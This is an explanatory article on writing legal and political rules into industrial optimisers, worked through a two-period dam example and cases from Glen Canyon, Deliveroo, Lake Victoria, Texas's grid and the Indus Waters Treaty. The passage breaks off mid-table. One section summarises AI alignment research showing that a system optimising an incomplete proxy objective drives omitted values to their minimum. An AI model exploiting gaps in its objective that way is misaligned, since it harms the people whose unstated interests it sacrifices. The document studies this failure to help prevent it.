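# Encoding legal and political constraints in industrial optimisers

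## How an automated optimiser works and where a rule can enter it

An optimiser is software that chooses values for a set of decisions to make a stated quantity as large or as small as possible. Companies and public agencies use optimisers to run power grids, reservoirs, airline schedules, vehicles and process plants. Much of this activity is subject to laws, treaties and political agreements. These rules constrain the optimiser's plan only if someone writes them into the problem the software solves or sets up a way to enforce them from outside the software.

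On the electricity grid, for example, power station owners submit priced offers. The grid operator's software sorts these from cheapest to most expensive and accepts them in that order until supply meets demand (ISO New England, *Who decides where New England's electricity comes from?*, 2026). Engineers call this economic dispatch. *On the Viability of Stochastic Economic Dispatch for Real-Time Energy Market Clearing* (Zhao, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) describes the fuller problem that American grid operators solve every five minutes, which is to minimise the combined cost of energy and reserve capacity within physical and reliability limits.

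### The parts of the problem

The decisions are the numbers the software may set, such as the output of each power station. The objective is the quantity it maximises or minimises, here cost. A constraint is a condition, usually an equation or inequality, that limits which plans the optimiser may choose. Input data describe current conditions. In Texas, market participants report the limits of their plants every few seconds, and a network analysis before each run supplies the limits on transmission lines, according to *Real Time Market Operations* (2025), a set of training slides from ERCOT, the state's grid operator. The objective, constraints and input data together make up the specification, the full statement of what the optimiser has to do.

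For a dam, the optimiser sets how much water to release, how much to store and how much power to generate in each period. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Exact Classical Solvers* (2025) formulates this problem with several constraints. One ensures that no water appears or vanishes between periods. Others limit storage and release, and another requires a minimum ecological flow in the river downstream. The flow requirement is an inequality, like the limit on the turbines, and the solver (the part of the software that does the searching) handles both in the same way.

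The horizon is the period an optimiser plans for in one run, and it varies widely. Brazil's official hydropower planning model, Newave, plans five years ahead in monthly steps (Bueno, Diniz and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of environmental constraints in hydrothermal energy planning*). It assigns a value to the water in the reservoirs, which models with shorter horizons use as an input.

Most optimisers solve their problem repeatedly. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a common cycle called receding-horizon control. The system estimates its current state from measurements, solves the problem over the whole horizon, carries out only the first step of the plan, then repeats the cycle with the horizon moved one step forward. The later steps of any plan are therefore provisional, and a change to a limit takes effect at the next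 solve.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a similar loop that Google used to cool its data centres in 2018. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. From the actions that satisfied a set of safety constraints, it picked those with the lowest predicted energy use and sent them to the building.

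### A dam with two periods

Suppose a reservoir holds 100 units of water and the operator plans for two periods. A unit of water earns 20 in the first period and 60 in the second, and the turbines can pass all 100 units in either. If x is the release in the first period and y is the release in the second, the optimiser maximises 20x + 60y, subject to x + y ≤ 100, with x and y each between 0 and 100.

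The best plan is x = 0 and y = 100, which earns 6,000 but leaves the river below the dam without water throughout the first period. If the law requires a release of at least 30 in the cheap period (x ≥ 30), the best plan becomes x = 30 and y = 70, which earns 600 + 4,200 = 4,800.

The rule costs 1,200, or 40 for each of the 30 units. That 40 is the rule's shadow price, which is the change in the best achievable objective when a constraint loosens by one unit. With a minimum of 29, the operator would earn 4,840. Every constraint that limits the plan has a shadow price, including the supply of water. *Lagrangian Relaxation for Continuous-Time Optimal Control of Coupled Hydrothermal Power Systems* (2023) defines the shadow price of water as the cost a system saves when a little more of it reaches a downstream dam. In the example, with the minimum in force, the operator would use an extra unit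 of water in the high-price period and earn 60.

The cost of 40 per unit is the gap between the two electricity prices, so the same legal text can be cheap in one year and expensive in another. With prices of 35 and 45, the minimum release would cost 10 per unit and 300 in all. *The economic cost of hydropower environmental constraints under decreasing price volatility* finds more generally that flow rules cost less as prices grow steadier, and concludes that the best flow limit is then a tighter one.

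Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River in Arizona, is a real example. From 1963 to 1991 its operators ran it mainly to generate power when demand was high and met minimum flows the rest of the time, according to Harpman (1999), *Assessing the Short-Run Economic Cost of Environmental Constraints on Hydropower Operations*. As a result, the river below the dam rose and fell by 7 to 12 feet. A later regime set the minimum flow at 8,000 cubic feet per second between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. and 5,000 at night, according to *Glen Canyon Dam*, a page by the dam's adaptive management programme (GCDAMP).

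The cost of changing such rules is harder to estimate than in the example. WAPA, the federal agency that sells the dam's power, estimated that one set of proposed flow changes could cost as much as $222.03 million or could leave it $140,000 better off. The result depended on how much generation the dam lost and what replacement power cost.

### Which rules count as legal and which as political

A legal constraint is a limit that comes from a statute, a permit or a treaty. Brazil's federal water law, for example, requires planners to allow for many uses of water and gives people and livestock first claim on the reservoirs in a drought. Bueno and colleagues turn requirements like these into minimum and maximum outflows that depend on how full a reservoir is.

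At Glen Canyon, the law ranks power generation last. Harpman reports that it is "incidental" to every other purpose of the river works, including treaty obligations, farming and flood control. Yet the dam's releases followed the price of electricity for 28 years, probably because the rules left their hourly timing largely open. An annual operating plan sets the volume of water for the year and for each month. Within the month, operators had to maintain minimum flows but could otherwise release more water when power was more valuable.

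A political constraint comes from an agreement between governments, from a refusal to agree, or from a minister's order. The Colorado supplied all three in 2026. In April the trade site Energy Central reported that the federal government, operating under a temporary agreement among the seven states of the river basin, intended to cut the annual release from Lake Powell, the reservoir behind Glen Canyon Dam, from 7.48 to 6.0 million acre-feet. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.)

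The states had meanwhile failed to agree on what should follow. Axios' *Colorado River cuts loom after states miss deal* (2026) reported that they missed a deadline of 14 February. In August the Bureau of Reclamation's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) recorded that they still had no agreement and that new operations had to begin on 1 October regardless. The Interior Department (2026) then announced that its Secretary had signed operating guidelines for the next two years. The states' failure to agree affected the models only by leaving the Secretary to choose the numbers.

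The two categories overlap because a minister's order usually rests on powers that a statute grants. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) are a "final agency action", a formal administrative decision, and cover only the operating years 2027 and 2028. Anyone maintaining an optimiser for these reservoirs has to expect new figures after that.

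### Where the rule can enter

In the two-period example, the minimum release entered as a constraint, which is the most direct way to encode a rule. A rule can also enter in four other ways, and they do not all produce the same plan.

A government could change the objective by paying the operator a bonus for each unit of water released in the cheap period. A bonus of 39 changes nothing, because 20 + 39 is still less than 60. A bonus of 41 moves all 100 units into the cheap period. No bonus reliably produces a release of 30, but a charge of more than 40 on each unit of shortfall below 30 does. Engineers call this charge a penalty weight.

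A rule can also enter, less visibly, through the input data. An engineer could leave the equations unchanged and enter the turbines' capacity in the dear period as 70. The plan is then 30 and 70, as the law requires. But in a dry year with only 80 units in the reservoir, the optimiser sends 70 to the dear period and leaves 10 for the cheap one. This breaks the law, and the software gives no warning. Input data are the natural place for a rule that is itself a number, such as the annual release from Lake Powell.

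A filter on the output checks each action before the equipment carries it out. Here it would raise the first release from 0 to 30, and the next solve would start from the remaining 70 units. If the higher-priced period came first, the filter would act too late, because the optimiser would already have sold all 100 units at 60 and no water would remain for the minimum release. Google's system had two such checks, one against a list of constraints that the data centre's operators drew up and another in the local control system.

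The last route is a human operator's instruction. Gamble and Gao report that operators could leave AI control at any time and fall back on the site's ordinary rules. An instruction needs no reprogramming, but it lasts only as long as someone keeps giving it, because the specification is unchanged.

### Controllers that learn

A controller trained by reinforcement learning need not solve a new optimisation problem at each step. During training, a program tries actions, often in a simulation, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a function that maps the system's measured state to an action. The reward sets the policy's objective during training, and a standard policy has no separate list of constraints that an engineer could amend afterwards.

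Most deployed systems of this type stop learning once they enter service. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that they should keep learning because the right goal can shift after deployment, for example when regulations change. Continued learning would help with a new law only if someone also changed the reward, since further training on the old reward reinforces the old aim.

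*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning controller for a research factory's heating network. The reward was a weighted sum of money costs and other terms, such as deviations from the target temperature and breaches of a minimum running time. The engineers also enforced limits outside the reward. A mask removed any action that would switch off a combined heat and power unit within three hours of its start, and a conventional controller took over whenever the temperature of a storage tank left its permitted range. According to the paper, even a new energy pricing model may require engineers to adapt the simulation and retrain the learned controller.

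Outer safeguards matter because training alone gives weak assurance that a controller will respect limits such as emission caps. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), standard methods do not guarantee this, either while the controller learns or once it is in use. Process plants typically need a limit to hold at every time step, but the usual methods for adding constraints to reinforcement learning mostly ensure that it holds only on average.

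Some systems combine learning with a search at run time. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one that cut energy use by about 9% and 13% in tests on the cooling plants of a university and a commercial complex. At each step, the software generated some 100,000 candidate actions within the limits on the controls. It discarded those that a neural network predicted would break a limit on temperatures or other readings, and chose among the rest. An engineer could add a limit on the controls to such a system without retraining, but a limit on a new kind of reading would require training a model to predict that reading.

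### The wrong problem, solved well

If the operator of the two-period dam forgets to enter the minimum release, the solver returns 0 and 100 and correctly reports that no plan earns more than 6,000. The turbines and sensors all work, but the operator is breaking the law. This is a specification error, in which the software correctly solves the wrong problem. One form is a missing rule, meaning a legal or political requirement with no counterpart in the specification. Another is a mistyped value, such as 3 instead of 30.

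In a solver failure, the specification contains the minimum of 30, but the software returns a plan with 10. Engineers can catch this by comparing the plan with the specification. In an equipment failure, the plan contains 30, but a gate sticks and lets through 12. Engineers can catch this by comparing the river's flow with the plan. Neither comparison reveals a rule missing from the specification, because the flow, plan and specification all agree, so someone has to compare the specification with the law.

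Evidence from the neighbouring field of industrial control systems suggests that specification errors are common. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving these systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of cases, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. The sample is small, and the analysis dates from 1995, though HSE's *Out of control* (2003) maintains that its findings still apply. The analysis also concerns control systems in general, and "inadequate specification" covers far more than forgotten laws.

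Specifications can also be too strict. At the sites that Luo and colleagues studied, the limits on the controls sometimes combined to leave no permissible action. Such a problem is called infeasible, which means that no plan satisfies all its hard constraints, the ones that no accepted plan may violate. Some limits on the readings were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. The final list had 59 constraints on the controls and 24 on the readings, and took numerous discussions to compile. The building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a rule, but they found it very hard to write down every rule in advance.

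## Why a rule left out of the objective tends to be broken

The dam operator who forgot the minimum release broke the law because water earned three times as much in the second period as in the first. With different prices the same mistake might have done no harm, so the example alone cannot establish a general claim. The general argument is that an optimiser gives no weight to anything its specification omits, and uses up slack, the room between a plan and a limit, wherever this improves the objective. When an omitted rule conflicts with the objective, the chosen plan will therefore tend to break it. This applies only to rules missing from the whole specification, since a rule that is left out of the objective but included as a constraint still binds the plan.

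### No weight for what is missing

A rule left out of the objective has no weight in it, almost by definition. Two plans that differ only in whether they obey the rule get the same score, so if breaking it adds even one cent of revenue, the optimiser will choose the plan that breaks it.

People do not tend to break a rule just because it was left out of their instructions. Economists have long studied contracts that leave cases out, whether by mistake or because drafting is expensive or enforcement difficult. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such contracts with the reward functions that engineers give to robots.

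An employee fills the gaps in a contract using a sense of what the community considers wrong. Engineers have to build an equivalent for a reward function, so *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* urges researchers to treat misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem, not merely as poor engineering.

A controller that learns from years of lawful operation may still follow rules that nobody wrote down, because it may stay close to what earlier operators did. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested favoured familiar actions because it penalised candidate actions on which its neural networks disagreed. But the old rule-based controller had varied its actions so little that networks trained on its records often ignored the actions altogether. The engineers ended up training only on data from the new controller, although they had about ten times as much from the old one, and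 probably lost any unwritten good habits in the old records.

### Slack that is worth something

Whether the premise about slack holds depends on the mathematical form of the problem. In the two-period dam, each unit of water moved from the lower-priced period to the higher-priced one gains 40, however much has already been moved. The optimiser therefore keeps moving water until it reaches a written limit, here that a release cannot be negative. Linear problems, in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums of the decisions, generally behave like this. When the permitted region is bounded, at least one best plan lies at a corner, where it meets several limits exactly.

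Other objectives have diminishing returns. Suppose each unit sold in the high-price period lowers the price there by 0.5. Moving water to that period then raises revenue only until the extra revenue from one more unit, 60 − y, has fallen to 20. The best plan is x = 60 and y = 40, which easily satisfies the omitted minimum of 30.

Equipment can have the same effect. With the original prices and turbines that pass at most 60 units per period, the best plan is 40 and 60, which is also lawful. If the owner then installs turbines that can pass 100, the best plan becomes 0 and 100, which breaks the law. The law has not changed, and the only change to the equations is the number for turbine capacity.

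Many rules never conflict with the objective, and this may well be true of most rules that apply to a given plant. An engineer can check a particular rule by adding it and solving again. If the plan stays the same, leaving the rule out does no harm for now. But the engineer must already know about the rule to run this check, and the result may change if prices or equipment change.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

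*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states the argument mathematically. It describes the world by L attributes. People's overall utility, U, is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

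The designers can describe only J of these L attributes to the machine. The machine maximises a proxy objective that rises with those J attributes.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose an unmentioned attribute ended above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some room under the constraint, which the machine could use to raise a mentioned attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

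The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below zero. If the system maximises only revenue plus engagement, it ends with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two. This proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while total utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

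A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss is unbounded. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee that, for any level u and any incomplete proxy, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The result does not depend on the machine's algorithm.

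Not all of this applies to a regulated plant. A river's flow cannot fall below zero, so the damage from leaving out a minimum release is limited, though a dry riverbed is still serious. The model also assumes that every attribute competes for the same room, an assumption disputed by the objection about harmless omissions. And the law usually sets a threshold, so an attribute can be at its physical minimum and still be lawful, for example if leakage through the dam already exceeds the required flow. The theorem is best read as a precise account of what happens when the conflict exists, and it does not estimate how often that is.

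One remedy the paper examines is for the machine to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy correctly reflects utility with those values fixed, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Holding the attributes fixed is difficult because there are many of them and nobody has listed them.

The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. This cannot help if the machine will destroy a great deal of something the objective omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the best policy then is to switch it off at once. If the machine wastes nothing, people can do better by including in the objective the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of room, then updating the list as conditions change. Each revision is an improvement as long as the machine changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision. For a plant, this favours reviewing the specification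 regularly over relying on one careful draft.

### Brill's remedy: several good plans

Public planners met the same difficulty long before this theorem. In 1979 the engineer E. Downey Brill argued in *Management Science* that optimisation models for public planning always leave out important issues. Some are hard to measure, and others emerge only when people see a concrete plan and object to it. The plan that scores best is therefore best only on the issues the model includes, and people who weigh all the issues may reasonably prefer a plan that scores worse. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on alternative solutions in power systems, still cites the article.

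The remedy is to have the optimiser generate several plans that score nearly as well as the best one but differ greatly from it. *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (2023) traces the first method, called Hop-Skip-Jump, to Brill and colleagues in the 1980s. The planner finds the best plan and decides how much worse another plan may score. The software then searches within that limit for a plan that relies as little as possible on the decisions prominent in the earlier plans, and repeats the search to produce more.

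On the two-period dam, the best plan earns 6,000 and relies entirely on the second release. If the planner allows a 10% loss, the software finds the smallest second release that still earns 5,400, which gives releases of 15 and 85. Allowing a 20% loss gives releases of 30 and 70, which is the lawful plan, even though the law is not in the model. This works only because the allowance is as large as the loss the rule causes, and somebody still has to recognise the plan as the lawful one.

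The same calculation can expose a conflict between a rule and the objective. Every plan within 10% of the maximum revenue releases at least 85 units in the high-price period, so any rule that reserves more than 15 units for the low-price period will cost more than 10% of revenue. A condition that all near-optimal plans meet is called a necessary condition for near-optimality, a concept that *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* credits to Dubois and Ernst.

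Choosing among many plans is a task in itself. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, interviewed stakeholders about their objectives, used the answers to guide the search, and then ranked 691 alternatives for an energy transition by the stakeholders' preferences. The ranking helped show where stakeholders agreed and where they conflicted. This method suits decisions that take months, but a grid operator who solves a new problem every five minutes has no time to consult anyone about alternatives.

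### Overrides and safety margins in cooling plants

One could still object that operators override bad plans and that safety margins absorb errors. The cooling trials of Luo and colleagues are relevant to both objections. The building managers there had never needed to state their requirements as mathematics, and the results were sometimes strange. The upper limit on one temperature depended on six other quantities through nested minimums and maximums, and managers could change some of those quantities. The engineers also found it very hard to get penalty weights for small breaches. In some cases, a sensor and its limit used different units.

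The engineers noticed overly strict constraints when the software had no permissible action left, or when the conventional controller took a useful action that the new one's constraints ruled out. A missing requirement produces neither signal and is found only if someone looks at what the plant is doing and objects. The errors in the paper are therefore weak evidence of how many requirements remained unlisted.

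The building's own management system checked each action and could modify it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learning controller also handed control back to the conventional one when it could find no safe action. However, an automatic check is itself a list of rules and can have the same gaps. A human override requires a person who knows the rule, notices the breach and has time to act. Luo and colleagues give no figures on how often people intervened.

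The controller added a margin, based on its own uncertainty, to each predicted reading before comparing it with the limit. This guards against poor predictions but can't protect an unlisted requirement, which has no limit to add a margin to. For example, a dam operator can enter a minimum flow of 33 instead of 30 to allow for a gate that lets through slightly too little, but that safeguard is missing if the operator enters no minimum at all.

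Little industrial evidence has appeared since these two trials. The 2026 survey still relies on them to support reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and it distinguishes them from a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Each trial ran for three months, which is too short to show much about how such a controller performs when the rules around it change.

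### Deliveroo: a rule absent from the model

Until 2 November 2020, the food delivery company Deliveroo used a score to decide which of its Italian riders could book shifts first. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) explains that the system calculated how many riders the week's demand would require and offered a matching number of shifts. Riders with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m., while the others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m. and choose from what remained.

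The score had two parts, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a shift but failed to log in within 15 minutes of its start, unless the rider had cancelled at least 24 hours ahead. Participation measured availability at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. Neither part took account of why a rider was absent, so riders lost standing for striking just as they did for oversleeping.

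Three trade unions sued in December 2019. At the end of December 2020, the Tribunale di Bologna held that the booking system was discriminatory. Italian law prohibits discrimination on grounds of belief in access to work, and the court interpreted belief to include trade union activity. The score conflicted directly with the right to take part in that activity, because a strike withdraws labour when the employer wants it and the score rewarded riders for being available at those times.

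The court treated the company as responsible for leaving the rule out of the model. VareseNews (2021) quotes the court's finding that ignoring the reasons for absence was a "conscious choice" by the company. A court may care more about what a specification's owners know than about what the specification contains.

The case is weaker evidence about optimisers in particular, because a simple scoring formula would produce the same effect without searching for a best plan. The court also could not examine the algorithm and relied on witnesses who had used the system, according to IOE, an international employers' organisation. The case supports the premise that software gives no weight to what its specification omits, but it does not test the premise about slack.

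### Lake Victoria: a rule known and disregarded

Lake Victoria drains into the White Nile through dams at Jinja in Uganda. After the completion of the first dam, now called Nalubaale, in the 1950s, Uganda's colonial government agreed with Egypt and Sudan to release only as much water as would have flowed naturally. The resulting rule, the Agreed Curve, is an equation that any optimiser could take as a constraint:

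Q = 132.923 (h − 8.486)^1.686

Here h is the lake's level in metres at the local gauge and Q is the release in cubic metres per second. The curve gives a release of about 1,054 at 11.9 metres and about 716 at 11.2 metres. The lake fell below 11.2 metres in August 2004, so the rule required much smaller releases than before.

According to International Rivers' *Addendum Lake Victoria Report*, the dams released 194% of what the curve prescribed from September 2004 to early March 2006. International Rivers campaigns against large dams and obtained the data from an anonymous source, but it attributes the daily figures to Eskom Uganda, the company that operated the dams. The data set lists the curve's discharge alongside the actual one, so if the records are genuine, the operator had figures showing how far it was breaking the rule. The Ugandan government denied the charges, as International Rivers'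 *World Bank Financed Dam Draining Lake Victoria* acknowledges.

A second power station, Kiira, had made larger releases possible. USDA's *Low water levels observed on Lake Victoria* links the additional outflow to the extra turbine capacity. Larger turbines ended compliance in the two-period example in much the same way. Daniel Kull, who wrote the original report on the releases, calculated that the releases caused 55% of the lake's fall in 2004 and 2005 and that drought caused the other 45%. According to SpaceDaily's *Uganda Secretly Draining Lake Victoria Says Environmental Report*, Kull thought Kiira's demands and the reduced inflow had made the curve "difficult, if not impossible" to follow.

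None of these accounts mentions an optimiser, so the case cannot show that software caused the breach. It does show that an exact formula does not guarantee compliance. Adding a missing rule to the specification repairs an omission, but people willing to disregard a rule can also remove it from the software or ignore the resulting plan. An outside party can detect this only by comparing the actual releases with what the law allows. Kull did so with estimates based on reports written for the Ugandan government and other public information. Releases in the data the anonymous source later supplied were about 6% higher than Kull had estimated.

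### Texas: a missing condition, then an order

Texas pays generators only for the energy they produce, so it relies on high prices to attract supply in a shortage. Its Public Utility Commission created a formula, run on ERCOT's computers, that raises the price as reserves shrink. During blackouts the price should approach the value of lost load, the amount a customer would pay to avoid losing power. In February 2021 the commission's rules set that value at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, which was also the price ceiling.

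That month Winter Storm Uri knocked out almost half of the state's generating equipment. ERCOT ordered blackouts to prevent the grid from collapsing, yet the price at times dropped to about $1,200. *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024), a Supreme Court of Texas decision, gives ERCOT's explanation. The operator had to hold some energy in reserve to keep the system stable, and it believed the price dropped because the formula treated these reserves as a sign that the blackouts had ended.

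On 15 February the commission ordered ERCOT to account for the blackouts in its prices. In a notice that night, ERCOT (2021) said it would total the demand it had disconnected in each interval and enter that figure in an existing field meant for transfers of load between grids. This added the missing condition through the input data, without changing the formula.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas found another gap at the same time. A lower price cap was supposed to protect consumers once generators had earned enough in a year. The rule set this cap at $2,000 or 50 times the natural gas price index, whichever was greater, so with the index above $180 it would exceed the normal ceiling of $9,000. The commission's *Second Order Directing ERCOT to Take Action* (2021) suspended the lower cap as contrary to the rule's purpose.

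ERCOT's manual change fixed the omission within a day of the first blackouts, but it stayed in place until 19 February, which the independent market monitor considered too long. Mondaq reports that the monitor supported the order but wanted ERCOT to correct the prices for the last 33 hours, arguing that prices should not reflect lost load when customers are receiving power.

Luminant, a power company that said it had lost a net billion dollars buying electricity at the ceiling price, challenged the orders. In 2023 an appeals court held that they exceeded the commission's powers because the statute favours competitive prices. The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision on 14 June 2024. It held that grid reliability may sometimes have to take priority over competition, and that the commission decides when. It ruled only on whether the orders were legal, and declined to judge whether the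 higher price or the blackouts had saved the grid.

ERCOT had meanwhile added the missing condition to its standing rules, which set the price at the cap during blackouts. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that the court dismissed a challenge to this change for lack of jurisdiction on the same day. In December 2025 a bankruptcy judge rejected a claim that ERCOT had taken the property of Entrust Energy, a retailer that failed after the storm, but let a claim of gross negligence stand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Grid Didn't Take Entrust's Customer Contracts, Judge Rules* (2025). On 27 March 2026 the state's Supreme Court let stand the dismissal of claims by some 20,000 plaintiffs over generators' liability for the outages, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), Luminant's lawyers. That ruling did not affect the 2024 decision on prices.

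## A water treaty as constraints on a hydropower plant

The Agreed Curve on Lake Victoria is easy to encode because anyone who knows the lake's level can calculate the lawful release. The Indus Waters Treaty, which India, Pakistan and the World Bank signed in 1960, has a release rule that an engineer can copy into an optimiser almost word for word. It also has a storage limit that depends on India's forecast of electricity demand, even though India is the country the limit restrains.

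Under the treaty, India must let the Indus, the Jhelum and the Chenab flow to Pakistan, subject to listed exceptions. One exception lets India generate electricity from these rivers. Annexure D of the treaty sets the terms for new run-of-river hydropower plants, which store only enough water to shift generation by a few hours or days. The treaty's term for this stored water is pondage.

### The release rule

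Paragraph 15 of Annexure D limits how far a plant may alter the timing of the river. Over a week, the plant must release as much water as it receives. On each day, it must release at least 30% and at most 130% of that day's inflow. If I is the volume that arrives on a given day and R is the volume that the plant releases, the constraints are:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R₇ = I₁ + I₂ + … + I₇

0.3 I ≤ R ≤ 1.3 I on each day

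On the Chenab above the town of Ramban, the lower limit is 50% instead of 30%. Below Ramban, the plant can't move water between days, so R = I every day. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), India has pointed out that these duties become stricter as a site gets closer to territory that Pakistan administers.

Suppose a plant above Ramban receives 1,000 units of water a day. It may release 500 on Saturday and 500 on Sunday, when electricity may be worth less. It can then release the extra 1,000 units over the other five days, for example by releasing 1,200 on each. It could not release all the extra water on Friday, because that day's total of 2,000 units would exceed its maximum of 1,300.

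These conditions are all linear, like the minimum release in the two-period dam, so the main practical difficulty is the input data. The daily limits are percentages of the same day's inflow, which nobody knows until the day is over, so the optimiser has to start from a forecast and correct the planned release as measurements come in.

### When the week begins

Paragraph 16 starts the treaty's day at 8 a.m. and its week at 8 a.m. on Saturday, both in Indian Standard Time. The balance required by Paragraph 15 therefore applies to these fixed weeks, although its phrase "any period of seven consecutive days", read alone, could mean every run of seven days.

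This looks like a clerical detail, but it changes what the plant can do. Let d be the water that the plant adds to its store on a given day, I − R, which is negative when the store shrinks. If every run of seven days had to balance, then both of these would hold:

d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇ = 0

d₂ + d₃ + … + d₈ = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives d₈ = d₁. The same argument works for every later pair of runs, so each day's storing or releasing would have to repeat a week later. A plant that stored 400 units on one Wednesday would have to store 400 on every Wednesday afterwards, and the operator could not adjust for a public holiday or a broken turbine.

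With fixed weeks, d₁ to d₇ need only add up to zero within each week, so the store must return to the same level every Saturday at 8 a.m. The operator can choose six of the seven daily releases freely within the daily limits, and those six determine the seventh.

This freedom is a disadvantage for Pakistan, which is downstream. Suppose inflow is constant and the plant releases 130% of it from Saturday to Tuesday, then 60% from Wednesday to Friday. The next week it reverses the order, with 60% from Saturday to Monday and 130% from Tuesday to Friday. Total releases equal total inflow in each week and every day is lawful, but the river below the dam runs at 60% of its natural flow for six days in a row. The operator can do this only if the reservoir has room for 2.4 days' worth of inflow.

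Software that plans on a moving horizon also has to account for the treaty's fixed week. If it solves the problem again on Wednesday, it needs the volumes that the plant has received and released since Saturday as input. The treaty day starts at 8 a.m. in India, which is 2.30 a.m. in Coordinated Universal Time, the default in many computer systems. A burst of generation from 7 a.m. to 9 a.m. therefore falls half in one treaty day and half in the next, but a program that starts its day at midnight would count all of it in one.

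### A tolerance and an exemption

Paragraph 17 allows a 10% tolerance in volume. Some tolerance is unavoidable because nobody can measure a river precisely enough to confirm that two weekly totals are equal. The tolerance replaces the weekly equation with two limits, so the plant must release between 90% and 110% of the volume it receives each week.

The daily limits are harder to adjust. A 10% tolerance would lower the 50% minimum to 45% if it means 10% of the minimum, or to 40% if it means 10% of the day's inflow. Two careful engineers could choose differently, and experiments on how people interpret rules try to measure this sort of disagreement. The paragraph also leaves open whether an operator may use the tolerance week after week. A plant that always held back 10% of its inflow would add 70% of a day's inflow to its store every week until the reservoir was full.

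An optimiser would use this slack whenever doing so improved its objective. A safer design makes the software plan for exact balance and applies the 10% tolerance only when checking the measured flows afterwards.

The tolerance would not have made the stricter reading of the seven-day rule workable. Raising one day's release from 60% to 130% of the daily inflow increases the weekly total by 70% of a day's inflow, or exactly 10% of seven days' inflow. A plant that started from a balanced pattern could therefore change one such day, but not two in succession.

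Paragraph 17 also suspends the release rule while a plant fills its dead storage, the water below the plant's lowest operating level. In software, this exemption is a switch that turns the constraints off. Somebody has to set the switch, and if they leave it on by mistake, the software stops applying the rule without warning.

How often the exemption applies depends on how often a plant can empty its dead storage, which another part of the annex restricts by limiting the size and height of openings low in the dam. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025), a press release, explains that such limits were central to easing Pakistan's concerns in the negotiations. Pakistan feared that India could release nearly all the water in a reservoir and then withhold a large volume to refill it.

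A rule for India's Kishenganga plant, on a tributary of the Jhelum, needs no switch. In 2013 an earlier court of arbitration ordered India to release at least 9 cubic metres a second below the plant. When less than that arrives from upstream, India must release all of it. An engineer can write this as a minimum release equal to 9 cubic metres a second or the day's average inflow, whichever is smaller. This formula includes the exception, so a drought cannot make the rule impossible to obey.

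### India's calculation for the Kiru plant

Paragraph 8(c), which caps a plant's pondage at twice the "Pondage required for Firm Power", is the rule that is hard to translate into a constraint. The treaty defines pondage as storage of "only sufficient magnitude" to cover changes in the turbines' discharge caused by daily and weekly variations in load, the grid's demand for electricity from the plant. Firm power is the power the plant can generate from the minimum mean discharge, a historically low flow.

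The Permanent Court of Arbitration reproduces a table from India's design calculation for Kiru, a 624-megawatt plant on the Chenab that India notified Pakistan about in 2021. India worked through one hypothetical week at very low flow to find out how much storage the treaty would allow, and every day in the table obeys paragraph 15. Kiru was not in dispute before the court, which used the table to illustrate India's method.

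The river supplies a constant 65 cubic metres a second (cumecs). One cumec flowing for an hour delivers 3,600 cubic metres, or one cumec-hour, so the inflow is 1,560 cumec-hours a day. The plant may release between 780 and 2,028 cumec-hours a day. India assumed that 16.33 cumecs would always pass down the river for environmental reasons, and that all four turbines would run at full output, using 586 cumecs, for a short time each evening.

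| Day, from 8 a.m. | Hours at full output | Release (cumec-hours) | Share of inflow | Storage at 8 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 0.95 | 950 | 61% | 1,206 |
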